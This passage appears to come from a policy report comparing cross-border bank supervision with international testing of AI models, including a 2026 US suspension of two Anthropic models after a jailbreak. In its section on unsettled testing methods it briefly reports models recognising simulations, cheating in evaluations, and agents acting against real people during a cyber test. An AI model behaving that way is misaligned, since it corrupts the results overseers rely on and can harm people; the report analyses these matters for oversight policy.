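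If the Canadian bank from the earlier example wants to use one model for the whole group, its home supervisor has to approve it. The Brazilian supervisor may also have to approve it for the Brazilian subsidiary. According to the Basel Committee, reviewing and approving models was one of the tasks that brought supervisors into closer cooperation under Basel II, the capital rules of 2004. The Basel Committee's current guidelines divide the work roughly like this:

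1. The home supervisor discusses the bank's plans with its senior managers and passes them on to the hosts concerned.
2. The supervisors agree on who will examine what, so that they do not repeat each other's work. The home supervisor draws up a plan and explains it to the bank, and each host makes sure that the local subsidiary has received it.
3. Supervisors can exchange their decisions, the conditions attached, their reasons and a summary of the work behind them.
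4. The home supervisor decides for the group, but the subsidiary must still meet the host's own legal requirements. If the two supervisors reach different conclusions, they should try hard to reconcile them.

The home supervisor usually leads because the people who built and manage the model work at head office. A host supervisor may be better placed to lead if the local subsidiary uses a different technique or runs a business line for the whole group. If the Canadian bank managed all its farm lending from São Paulo, the Brazilian supervisor could lead the review of the farm-loan model. The Canadian supervisor would still need enough information to meet its responsibility for the group.

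A host may rely entirely on the home supervisor's approval where the bank manages its risks centrally or applies the same techniques everywhere. This saves the host and the bank work and stops the bank from exploiting differences between two sets of rules. But some hosts are legally required to decide for themselves. A host may also refuse to rely on a home supervisor that does not oversee the whole group effectively.

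The home supervisor can also miss things that matter only locally. Suppose the model applies Canada's annual default rate of 2 per cent to loans in Brazil, and assumes that the bank loses 40 per cent of what each defaulting borrower owes. On €1 billion of loans, the expected loss is €8 million a year. If 6 per cent of Brazilian borrowers default, the expected loss is €24 million. The Canadian supervisor might reasonably ignore a €16 million error in a very large group, but the same error could be serious for the Brazilian subsidiary. The host therefore checks the local data and assumptions. The Committee expects it to run its own additional tests only in "limited or rare cases", mainly for significant subsidiaries.

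### The joint AI tests of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the American and British AI institutes published their first results from testing the same model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release. They examined its biological, cyber and software capabilities and its safety through "separate but complementary tests", as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported. Dividing the work this way lets the institutes test more, but it does not show whether two testers would reach the same answer.

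Both institutes also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. At least one tester could use a version without safety filters, or one that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers need such versions to find out what a model can do, but these versions differ from the product that a host's citizens will use.

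The international network of AI institutes has published three joint exercises, which tell more about agreement between testers.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber skills of Mistral Large | Singapore for all ten languages, with Australia and Japan each repeating one; Britain for most cyber tests |
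| July 2025 | Unnamed models acting as agents | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; cyber skills | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office for cyber |

In the 2024 pilot, the three institutes' scores on the mathematics test differed by more than 5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code and records, and found that their programs parsed the model's answers differently and set different text limits. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

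The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and America's 82.7. The Americans had let the model reason step by step and had put more work into its instructions. None of the three had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. If the test had measured a dangerous skill with a legal limit of 80, only the American testers would have found the model over the limit.

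For the cyber tests in the second exercise, members agreed beforehand on their instructions to the model, which saved time later. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also reports that reviewers who knew the languages found errors in the automated grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

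Agents were harder to grade. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient. With only 156 tasks per language and a single run of each, chance could move a 40 per cent pass rate by about 8 points in either direction.

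The testers ran each cyber task ten times, and the results varied. In one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others. Some failures had little to do with the model. One task gave it the wrong file name, which caused four of its ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues are also inconsistent about which model did worse when they increased the randomness of its answers. They name one model in their detailed results and the other in their summary. A state that read only the summary would adjust its tests for the wrong model.

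### The network and its successors in 2026

In late 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. China and India, two large potential hosts, are not members, and China is also home to several leading developers.

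The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping records. These were the main sources of disagreement in the pilot. Members plan to work on agents next. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part.

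Pairs of states have continued to work together. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, so neither tester represented the developer's home state. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes found it well behind the leading American models. In one test of 41 tasks, those models fully succeeded on 20 and Kimi K3 on none, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

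TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed an attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial access. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, another team making ten attempts would have about a 35 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.9¹⁰). Two competent institutes could therefore report opposite results by chance.

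Britain's access to American models proved fragile. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, but reversed this decision in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The EU had already lost access to Anthropic's Mythos in June. A home state that asks hosts to rely on its review but prevents them from checking it is asking for more trust than a bank's home supervisor would.

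Two days after that report, Britain and Canada announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) that they would share information on the risks of frontier models and explore coordinated evaluations. This could give Canada results that it lacks the staff or access to produce itself, though Britain can share results only from tests it has been able to run.

### Which tests one state can run for everyone

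No AI institute has adopted the Basel procedure, so the division in the table is an inference from that procedure and the joint tests. A model's ability to help someone attack a computer network does not depend much on where the user lives, so one state can measure it for all the others. Whether the model gives safe advice in Kiswahili, or suits a particular hospital, depends on local facts that the lead tester may not know.

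| What is under test | Who runs the test | What each host still checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | One lead state for all | That the tested version is close enough to the one on sale, and that the records support the result |
| Safeguards in a particular language | One host for each language | Local expressions, names and services |
| Compliance with national law | Each host | The whole question, since another state cannot decide it |
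| Critical uses, such as reading scans | The host that depends on them | Results on local patients and equipment, and what staff do when the model is wrong |
| A version retrained for one country | The host where people use it | Other hosts check it only if it reaches them |

In banking, the home supervisor leads mainly because it has to question people at head office. A capability test needs a model and skilled testers, and a host state can have both. Britain led the cyber work in the July 2025 exercise and would be a sensible lead tester for an American model if the developer granted access. The United States would still have to review what Britain could not see, such as how the developer uses the model internally.

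Some local tests can also serve several countries. French is an official language in 27 countries, and France could test basic safeguards in French for all of them. Senegal would then need to check only what differs there. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks that mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service. For the Hindi version, Singapore's testers replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which people in India would recognise. This is like putting Brazilian default rates into a Canadian bank's model.

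But hosts need to run the model themselves to do this properly, and not all of them could. Adan and colleagues examined the documented role of every member in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote tasks and checked answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and provided the scoring method. Kiswahili was among the languages in which automated grading was least reliable. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. Direct access seems necessary for any host that wants to do more than check the language. Leading a part of every exercise would be a burden for a small institute, which might do better to specialise in its own languages.

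A host also has to repeat its local tests when the model improves, because a good result for one version could be misleading about the next. Canada's testers found that, for some kinds of task, two models behaved more safely in Farsi than in English. The main reason seemed to be that they were worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi. The testers expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

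### Whether testing methods are too unsettled

The main objection to relying on a foreign review is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well. The joint exercises offer plenty of evidence of this problem, including the 9-point gap in reading scores and the unreliable graders. Models can also distort their own results. Some agents in the July 2025 exercise recognised that they were in a simulation, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in its evaluations.

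Experience in banking suggests that supervisors can rely on each other before their methods agree. The Basel guidelines allow for home and host supervisors taking different approaches to the same bank and reaching different conclusions. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. For some banks, the differences between models were large enough to move a capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. The Committee attributed part of the variation in banks' figures to differences between supervisors.

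Supervisors kept the system of shared approval but limited how far a bank's own model could lower its capital requirement. Under reforms agreed in 2017, internal models can reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets to no less than 72.5 per cent of the standard figure. A bank that made only the company loans in the first example would need at least €58 million of capital, even if its own model produced a figure of €40 million. States could limit the harm from a mistaken AI review in a similar way, by requiring certain protections whatever the test results, such as secure storage of the weights and monitoring of agents.

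The comparison has limits. Borrowers default every year, so a bank can compare its model's predictions with what happened. No such record exists for checking a test of whether an AI model would help someone make biological weapons. A bank may also use the same model for years, while AI developers replace theirs within months, so there is less time to discover errors in a review before the next model arrives.

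These differences are a reason to treat a finding of danger differently from a finding of no danger. If a foreign institute reports that a model can carry out a dangerous task, a host should usually accept the finding once it has seen enough of the records to rule out cheating or a grading error, because one genuine success proves the ability. If the institute finds no danger, the model may be harmless, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or a broken task. A host should rely on such a result only if it knows which version the testers examined, how hard they tried to draw out the ability and how many attempts they made.

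Reviewers can share this much without publishing dangerous material. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's aims and methods, while withholding sensitive questions and details that would help people misuse a model. But hosts know little about the American reviews. The US government did not disclose the details of its testing agreements with developers, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news report from May 2026. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). A host would have trouble relying on CAISI's conclusions even if its methods were excellent.

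The reviewer may also have to stop work. After AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, the British institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the beginning of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If every host had depended on Britain for these tests, a developer could have released a model during the pause without any state having tested it. A college could avoid this by naming a second institute for each type of dangerous capability and having it repeat a sample of the lead's tests. The second institute would be ready to take over, and the other members could use its results to judge how far to trust the first.

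## Acting in a crisis: Lehman Brothers and the 2026 suspension of two Claude models

Authorities may have a single night to act in a crisis, but a joint review of a model can take weeks, and a bank's supervisory college may meet only once a year. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008 before its supervisors had agreed who would do what. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, apparently without warning its allies. In both cases people abroad depended on something the home country controlled, which was cash in 2008 and access to the models in 2026. Unlike Lehman, Anthropic did not go bankrupt, and most of its customers had the service back in less than three weeks.

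### Who supervised Lehman

The Lehman group consisted of 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries, according to the Basel Committee's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). The report examines how authorities handled four cross-border firms in the financial crisis. Supervisors use "resolution" to mean what public authorities do with a bank that is about to fail.

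Lehman's holding company was in New York, and its main European business was a London company, Lehman Brothers International (Europe). Staff could make a trade in one company and book it in another, so the legal structure did not match the way the business worked.

The home supervisor was the SEC, the American securities regulator. American law did not require investment banks to accept supervision of the whole group, but the EU expected it of foreign financial groups. The SEC therefore ran a voluntary supervision programme, which the EU accepted. Under it, the SEC monitored the holding company's capital and access to cash. Britain's FSA, as host, supervised the London company and relied largely on the SEC for a view of the whole group.

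This division of work resembled the Basel Concordat's, but the home supervisor was weak. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme on 26 September 2008, saying that voluntary regulation did not work. Neither the SEC nor any other American agency had the power to wind down the whole group. The United States had a special procedure for failing banks with insured deposits, but most of Lehman fell under ordinary bankruptcy law.

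### The night of 14 to 15 September 2008

Lehman's companies passed their surplus cash to the holding company in New York, which gave them what they needed for the next day's payments. The London company could therefore open each morning only if the holding company sent it money.

Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, American officials looked for a buyer for Lehman. Barclays, a British bank, was interested, but Lehman's trading partners would keep dealing with Lehman only if someone guaranteed its debts until the sale was complete. British rules required Barclays to get shareholder approval before giving such a guarantee, and the FSA did not waive the vote. The US government did not provide a guarantee either. The FSA had good reason to keep a British bank from taking on American losses of unknown size. But the two countries had never agreed who would bear that risk during a sale, and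 they could not reach an agreement that weekend.

The holding company filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. According to CESR, then the committee of Europe's securities regulators, the London directors concluded that their company could not continue because the daily cash would no longer arrive. They put it into administration in the early hours of that day.

Lehman's American trading company did not file for bankruptcy that day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had agreed to lend it enough to close in an orderly way, and Barclays bought much of its business within a week. The London company had no such lender. The Basel report uses this contrast to show that even a firm that is closing needs cash. The contrast also shows how a home authority's help can stop at the border.

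### What London could not reach

The administrators in London were four partners of the accounting firm PwC. They said that $8 billion had gone from London to Lehman's treasury in New York, and that they needed it for salaries, bills and creditors, according to *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal*. The figure was their claim, not a court's finding, and Lehman normally sent cash to New York. Accountancy Age's *Lehman won't return client assets for 'months'* reported that the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, had called for the return of £4.4 billion, roughly the same amount in sterling.

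On 19 September the New York bankruptcy judge, James Peck, postponed the question to deal first with the sale to Barclays, according to China Daily's *Send back $8b, Lehman Brothers Europe tells parent* (2008). He approved the sale just after midnight. This was a sensible priority because the American business was losing value every day, but it meant that London's claim to cash for its wages had to wait for a court in another country.

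Hedge funds and other clients had also left money and securities with the London company. British rules protected this property from Lehman's creditors but did not ensure that clients could get it back quickly. The administrators had to work out what belonged to each client and whether that client owed Lehman anything. Some of the property was held by other Lehman companies that had also failed.

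PwC first expected the work to take several months. In December 2008 it was still holding client money, partly because of how Lehman had kept the money. PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)* (2008) explains that Lehman had added up what it owed its clients and set aside a matching sum, a method that the FSA allowed. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2012 on a dispute over who could share in this money.

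By the end of June 2011 the administrators had recovered more than £30 billion, including $2.5 billion from Citigroup's custody business, according to Accountancy Age's *Lehman Brothers' administrators settle with Citigroup on $2.5bn* (2011). By 2014 the London company's ordinary creditors had received the full amount of their claims. But creditors in the American holding company's case recovered only 28 per cent, below the historical average for comparable firms, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The failure resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2013).

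The London company therefore turned out to have enough assets to cover its debts. In September 2008 it mainly lacked cash. A loan like the one in New York might have let it close in an orderly way, although nobody could have known that night what its assets would eventually sell for.

Other Lehman companies went through their own proceedings in places such as Switzerland, Japan, Hong Kong and Bermuda. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, New York Fed, 2014) puts the number of jurisdictions at more than 80. The Basel report describes coordination among the proceedings as "limited, at best". Each insolvency official had a legal duty to one company's creditors, and helping a foreign colleague could harm those creditors.

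### Fortis, a bank split between neighbours

Lehman's supervisors were on different continents and worked under very different laws. Fortis, a Belgian and Dutch banking and insurance group, should have been easier to handle. Its home supervisor was Belgian, and the Belgian and Dutch authorities had worked together on it for years. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg all considered it vital to their financial systems.

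In 2007 Fortis bought part of ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, and by the following summer it was struggling to pay for the purchase. In the last week of September 2008, large clients withdrew their deposits and other banks stopped giving Fortis overnight loans, so it had to borrow from the National Bank of Belgium.

The Dutch government then bought Fortis's Dutch businesses. Belgium took almost all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75 per cent of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. In December a Brussels court suspended that sale because Fortis's shareholders had not voted on it. The shareholders first rejected the arrangements, and the parties did not complete a renegotiated deal until 12 May 2009.

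According to the Basel Committee's report, the Dutch and Belgian supervisors interpreted the available information differently and disagreed about how urgent the problem was. They had developed a channel for sharing information over years of cooperation, but had not agreed on how to act on that information.

The same report shows that neighbouring governments can do better. When Dexia, another cross-border bank, needed help that autumn, Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed its borrowing. Belgium covered 60.5 per cent, France 36.5 per cent and Luxembourg 3 per cent. They based these shares broadly on the proportion of Dexia owned by investors and public bodies in each country, a ready-made formula that the governments dividing Fortis did not have.

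### Why each state protects its own creditors

On the day Lehman failed, Japan's financial regulator stopped the bank from taking its remaining assets out of the country. This was ring-fencing, as were the measures Iceland and Britain took a few weeks later. Ring-fencing can be rational for each state even when it leaves all of them worse off.

Suppose a failing bank owes 60 to creditors in each of two countries. If the countries sell its business together, they raise 100 and pay each country's creditors 50. If either country seizes the assets on its territory, the business breaks up and the assets in each country fetch only 45. A country that seizes assets pays its own creditors first, and those creditors can still claim the remaining 15 from the other country's assets unless that country has seized its assets too. The table shows how much a country's own creditors recover.

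| | The other country shares | The other country seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **The country shares** | 50 | 36 |
| **The country seizes** | 54 | 45 |

If only one country seizes local assets, its creditors receive 54 in total and the other country's receive 36. The seizing country's creditors get 45 at home and are still owed 15. The other country then divides its own 45 among claims of 15 and 60, so 9 goes abroad and 36 stays.

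Each country does better by seizing, whatever the other does. But if both seize, their creditors get 45 instead of the 50 they would get if both shared. A promise to share would solve the problem only if each government believed the other would keep it when the other's taxpayers were about to lose money. The Basel report considered a broad international agreement on sharing such costs unlikely and, at that stage, unenforceable.

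The report describes a disagreement within its drafting group over whether ring-fencing is harmful. Some members thought it made hosts intervene early and pushed the home state to deal with the bank's problems. Others replied that it deprives the rest of the banking group of cash and can cause the failure it is meant to guard against. Ring-fencing can also hurt a third country. When Kaupthing's British subsidiary failed, more than £590 million in assets belonging to Kaupthing's Isle of Man bank were stuck in Britain.

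The report recommended a middle course in which authorities assume that states will probably ring-fence in a crisis, and make sure that the bank's essential services in each country can survive it. It also recommended giving them the power to move those services to a sound bank or to a temporary one under public control.

### Crisis management groups

A supervisory college is too large to manage a crisis and has the wrong members. For each of the largest banks, the authorities also set up a crisis management group, which can include central banks and the bodies that would wind the bank up. The college shares information while the bank is running normally, and the crisis management group takes over when the bank may be about to fail. The group also leads the writing of a resolution plan, which sets out the bank's essential services and how to keep them going.

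The Basel Committee's current guidelines state that the moment of handover to the crisis group is not always clear, and the home supervisor judges it from the state of the bank. This is awkward because calling in the group signals to every member that the home supervisor fears a failure, and a member may then start to ring-fence local assets.

Hosts outside the crisis group depend on the home supervisor for information. The home supervisor should keep an emergency contact list and give an overview of the plan to any host that a failure could seriously affect, but the law may prevent it from saying much during the crisis. If a bank has no crisis management group, its college prepares a crisis plan that sets out what each authority would do.

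### Credit Suisse and the plan it did not use

Swiss, American and British authorities had worked for years on a resolution plan for Credit Suisse through the bank's crisis management group. Under the plan, the Swiss supervisor FINMA could cancel the existing shares and convert certain bonds into new ones, so that the bank would have fresh capital on Monday morning.

After customers had withdrawn huge sums from Credit Suisse, the Swiss authorities chose a takeover instead of using the bank's resolution plan. On Sunday 19 March 2023, they announced that UBS, the other large Swiss bank, would buy it for about 3 billion francs. The government used emergency law to bypass a shareholders' vote and backed the deal with public guarantees. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, argued that using the resolution plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

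The Financial Stability Board, which sets the international standards for such plans, concluded later that year that the authorities could have carried it out. Neither side can prove its case, since nobody has tried the method on a bank of that size. The lack of precedent also led ministers to prefer a sale, which they understood.

The preparation was still useful because the Swiss authorities needed foreign supervisors to accept the takeover within days, and those supervisors already knew the bank and each other. The Board also wanted home authorities to communicate better with countries outside the core group. For AI, this suggests preparing mainly for the steps that every decision requires, such as reaching the right people and keeping essential services running, because ministers may ignore a plan that tells them which decision to take.

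### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software.

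Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In one case, the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. An official told Curi that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

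At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

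Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Over the next two weeks, the company and the government reviewed the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often.

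On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls. Anthropic's commitments give host countries no right to information.

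### What the allies lost

The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos. After a meeting on 29 May, Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the bodies that the order cut off, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* had reported that the agency did not yet have active access. The EU therefore seems to have lost access that it had been offered but had not yet started using.

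ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, which ENISA did not get. The directive caused only part of the delay. The two sides also spent months arguing about the terms of access.

British officials spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt the United Kingdom. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that the answer was "zero chance". The EU also had to negotiate with Washington, because Anthropic could not lawfully restore access on its own.

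European politicians who agreed on little else said the cutoff showed how dependent Europe had become. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission called it "another wake-up call". More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The paper adds that trust between American and European cybersecurity specialists survived thanks to years of joint work. Their governments had no comparable channel for a dispute over access to AI.

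In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the damage with the aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time. The US government reassured Americans that a surveillance programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. An order that names foreigners can alarm them in the same way, even if Americans lose the service too.

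### A safety measure with an unsuitable instrument

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis interprets the order as a disputed safety measure that the government carried out with the wrong instrument. Many Europeans called it a "kill switch" aimed at them, but Christakis rejects this because the administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans.

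The government had few other options. No American law lets an agency recall an AI model the way it can recall a medicine. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. Export controls were ready to use, but they depend on whether the recipient is foreign, so they give the government no obvious way to stop an American from using an American model at home.

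The order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to danger. Its terms excluded a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. Its wording also had to fit an export law. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a product will reach the wrong hands abroad.

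*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports less charitable explanations for the order. Some observers saw it as punishment for Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as so dangerous.

Christakis's explanation fits the shutdown best, but it does not fully explain the recovery. When Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, the government approved only American organisations to use it. By then it was ring-fencing the model, whatever it had intended two weeks earlier. The government may have wanted to begin with users it could check easily, but allied cyber defenders could not know when they would get access.

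### The two cases side by side

| | Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Home oversight of the firm** | A voluntary SEC programme | Voluntary testing before release |
| **What users abroad depended on** | Daily cash from New York | Models under US jurisdiction |
| **Cause** | The parent ran out of money | The government restricted access over a security concern |
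| **Warning to hosts** | A weekend of failed rescue talks | No known warning |
| **Who got help first** | The American trading company | American organisations |
| **Time to recover** | Months or years for clients' property; until 2014 for London's ordinary creditors | 19 days for Fable 5; longer for Mythos 5 abroad |
| **What hosts could keep** | Assets on their own territory | Older models, if the developer kept them running |

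In both cases, a voluntary arrangement in the home country gave the government too few powers for an emergency. The SEC could not wind Lehman down, and in 2026 the government had to use export law to deal with a weak safeguard. Host countries had accepted the arrangement without knowing what would happen when it failed.

The AI case is much easier because it involved no insolvency. Anthropic still had its staff, money and models, so it could restore the service within a day of getting permission. Lehman's administrators spent years rebuilding records and selling assets. A mistaken shutdown of a model is therefore easier to reverse than a mistaken bankruptcy, which is a reason to let a home supervisor act quickly on incomplete evidence. But hospitals and cyber defenders can still suffer damage during those 19 days that restoring the service won't repair.

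The reason for ring-fencing also differs. A dollar that Japan keeps in Tokyo is not available to creditors in London, so in the worked example each country seized assets to protect its own creditors. With a model, the home state's main reason to exclude foreigners is fear of misuse, which it can reduce by checking who they are. A British engineer who uses Mythos takes almost nothing from an American one, apart from some computing capacity. An agreement on access to models should therefore be easier to reach than one on sharing a bank's losses.

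Host states, however, can do less on their own with an AI developer than with a bank. Lehman's hosts could freeze the assets on their territory. A state that seized a copy of Mythos from a local data centre would have the model without the company's engineers, monitoring or updates, and would probably face a serious dispute with the United States.

The security concern also makes early warning harder, because a jailbreak that leaks before the shutdown can still be used. But the home state can tell a hospital abroad that a tool is about to stop working without revealing the jailbreak.

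### A crisis protocol

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) suggests emergency backchannels between governments, and the German Marshall Fund wants a transatlantic forum for disputes over access. No group of states has adopted a protocol for stopping a model. The draft protocol below is an inference from the banking record and the events of June, and its time limits are judgment calls. It assumes a small crisis group within the developer's supervisory college, consisting of the home supervisor, host supervisors from countries whose critical services depend on the model, and any authority that can order a shutdown. In June that authority was the Commerce Department, which a group of only testers and safety officials would have left out.

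| Question | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| **Who may order a stop?** | The home supervisor may stop a model everywhere. A host may stop it only on its own territory. The developer may stop it at any time. Each authority names one official who can decide at night, and a deputy. |
| **On what grounds?** | The model, or a way around its safeguards, creates a serious danger that other available tools do not. The order covers users according to risk, not nationality. |
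| **Whom must they tell?** | The developer and the crisis group, then every other host on the emergency contact list. The same duty applies to an informal request to pause or limit a model. |
| **Within what time?** | In an emergency, the crisis group hears at the same moment as the developer, and other hosts within four hours. Otherwise all hosts get 72 hours' notice. Written reasons follow within 24 hours of an emergency order. |
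| **How long does it last?** | Seven days. The home supervisor can renew it, with reasons, after a second country's AI institute has seen the evidence. |
| **What continuity can hosts expect?** | The developer moves users to its best unaffected model at once. Critical services and vetted cyber defenders keep a monitored version if that is safe. Users who pose the same risk get access back at the same time, wherever they live. |
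| **What do hosts owe in return?** | They keep the warning secret, maintain a tested substitute for each critical use, and do not seize model weights while the home state follows the protocol. |

The protocol includes a rule on informal requests because the government first asked Anthropic to pause and then used its legal powers. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request. A protocol for formal orders alone would not cover such requests.

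The grounds need a common measure of danger. In July, Anthropic published a proposal for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. These criteria are sensible, but a developer should not be the only one to score its own product. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on added ability. The British AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, might have been able to check this over the weekend.

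Under the draft, officials in London would have received a call at 10.21 pm on 12 June, and those in Paris at 11.21 pm. They would still have lost Fable 5, but they could have told hospitals and banks which model to use in the morning. Opus 4.8 was available throughout, and Anthropic now automatically redirects requests that Fable 5 blocks to Opus 4.8. The home supervisor would have had to renew the order on 19 and 26 June. By the second renewal, it would have needed to explain why American cyber defenders could use Mythos 5 but vetted allied defenders could not.

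A dangerous flaw could take longer than the seven-day limit to repair, and a developer might wait for the order to lapse. Renewal should therefore be easy when the evidence is good. It should not require a vote of the crisis group, because a host that depends heavily on the model would have a motive to turn it back on too early.

The United States may see little reason to bind itself, but the protocol would leave it able to stop a model, and predictable treatment would help American companies sell abroad. Kerry reports that some 46 countries were already funding about 135 AI projects of their own, partly out of distrust of the United States. Allies also have some bargaining power, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Still, a government that feared an attack within hours might ignore a voluntary protocol, just as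 Switzerland set aside its plan for Credit Suisse.

A host can prepare for that without anyone's consent. The draft requires a tested substitute, because an untested one could fail on the first night. The crisis group could call every number on its list once a year, on a Friday evening, and have one hospital in each country work from the older model for an hour.

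## How well cooperation works, and when a stronger arrangement is better

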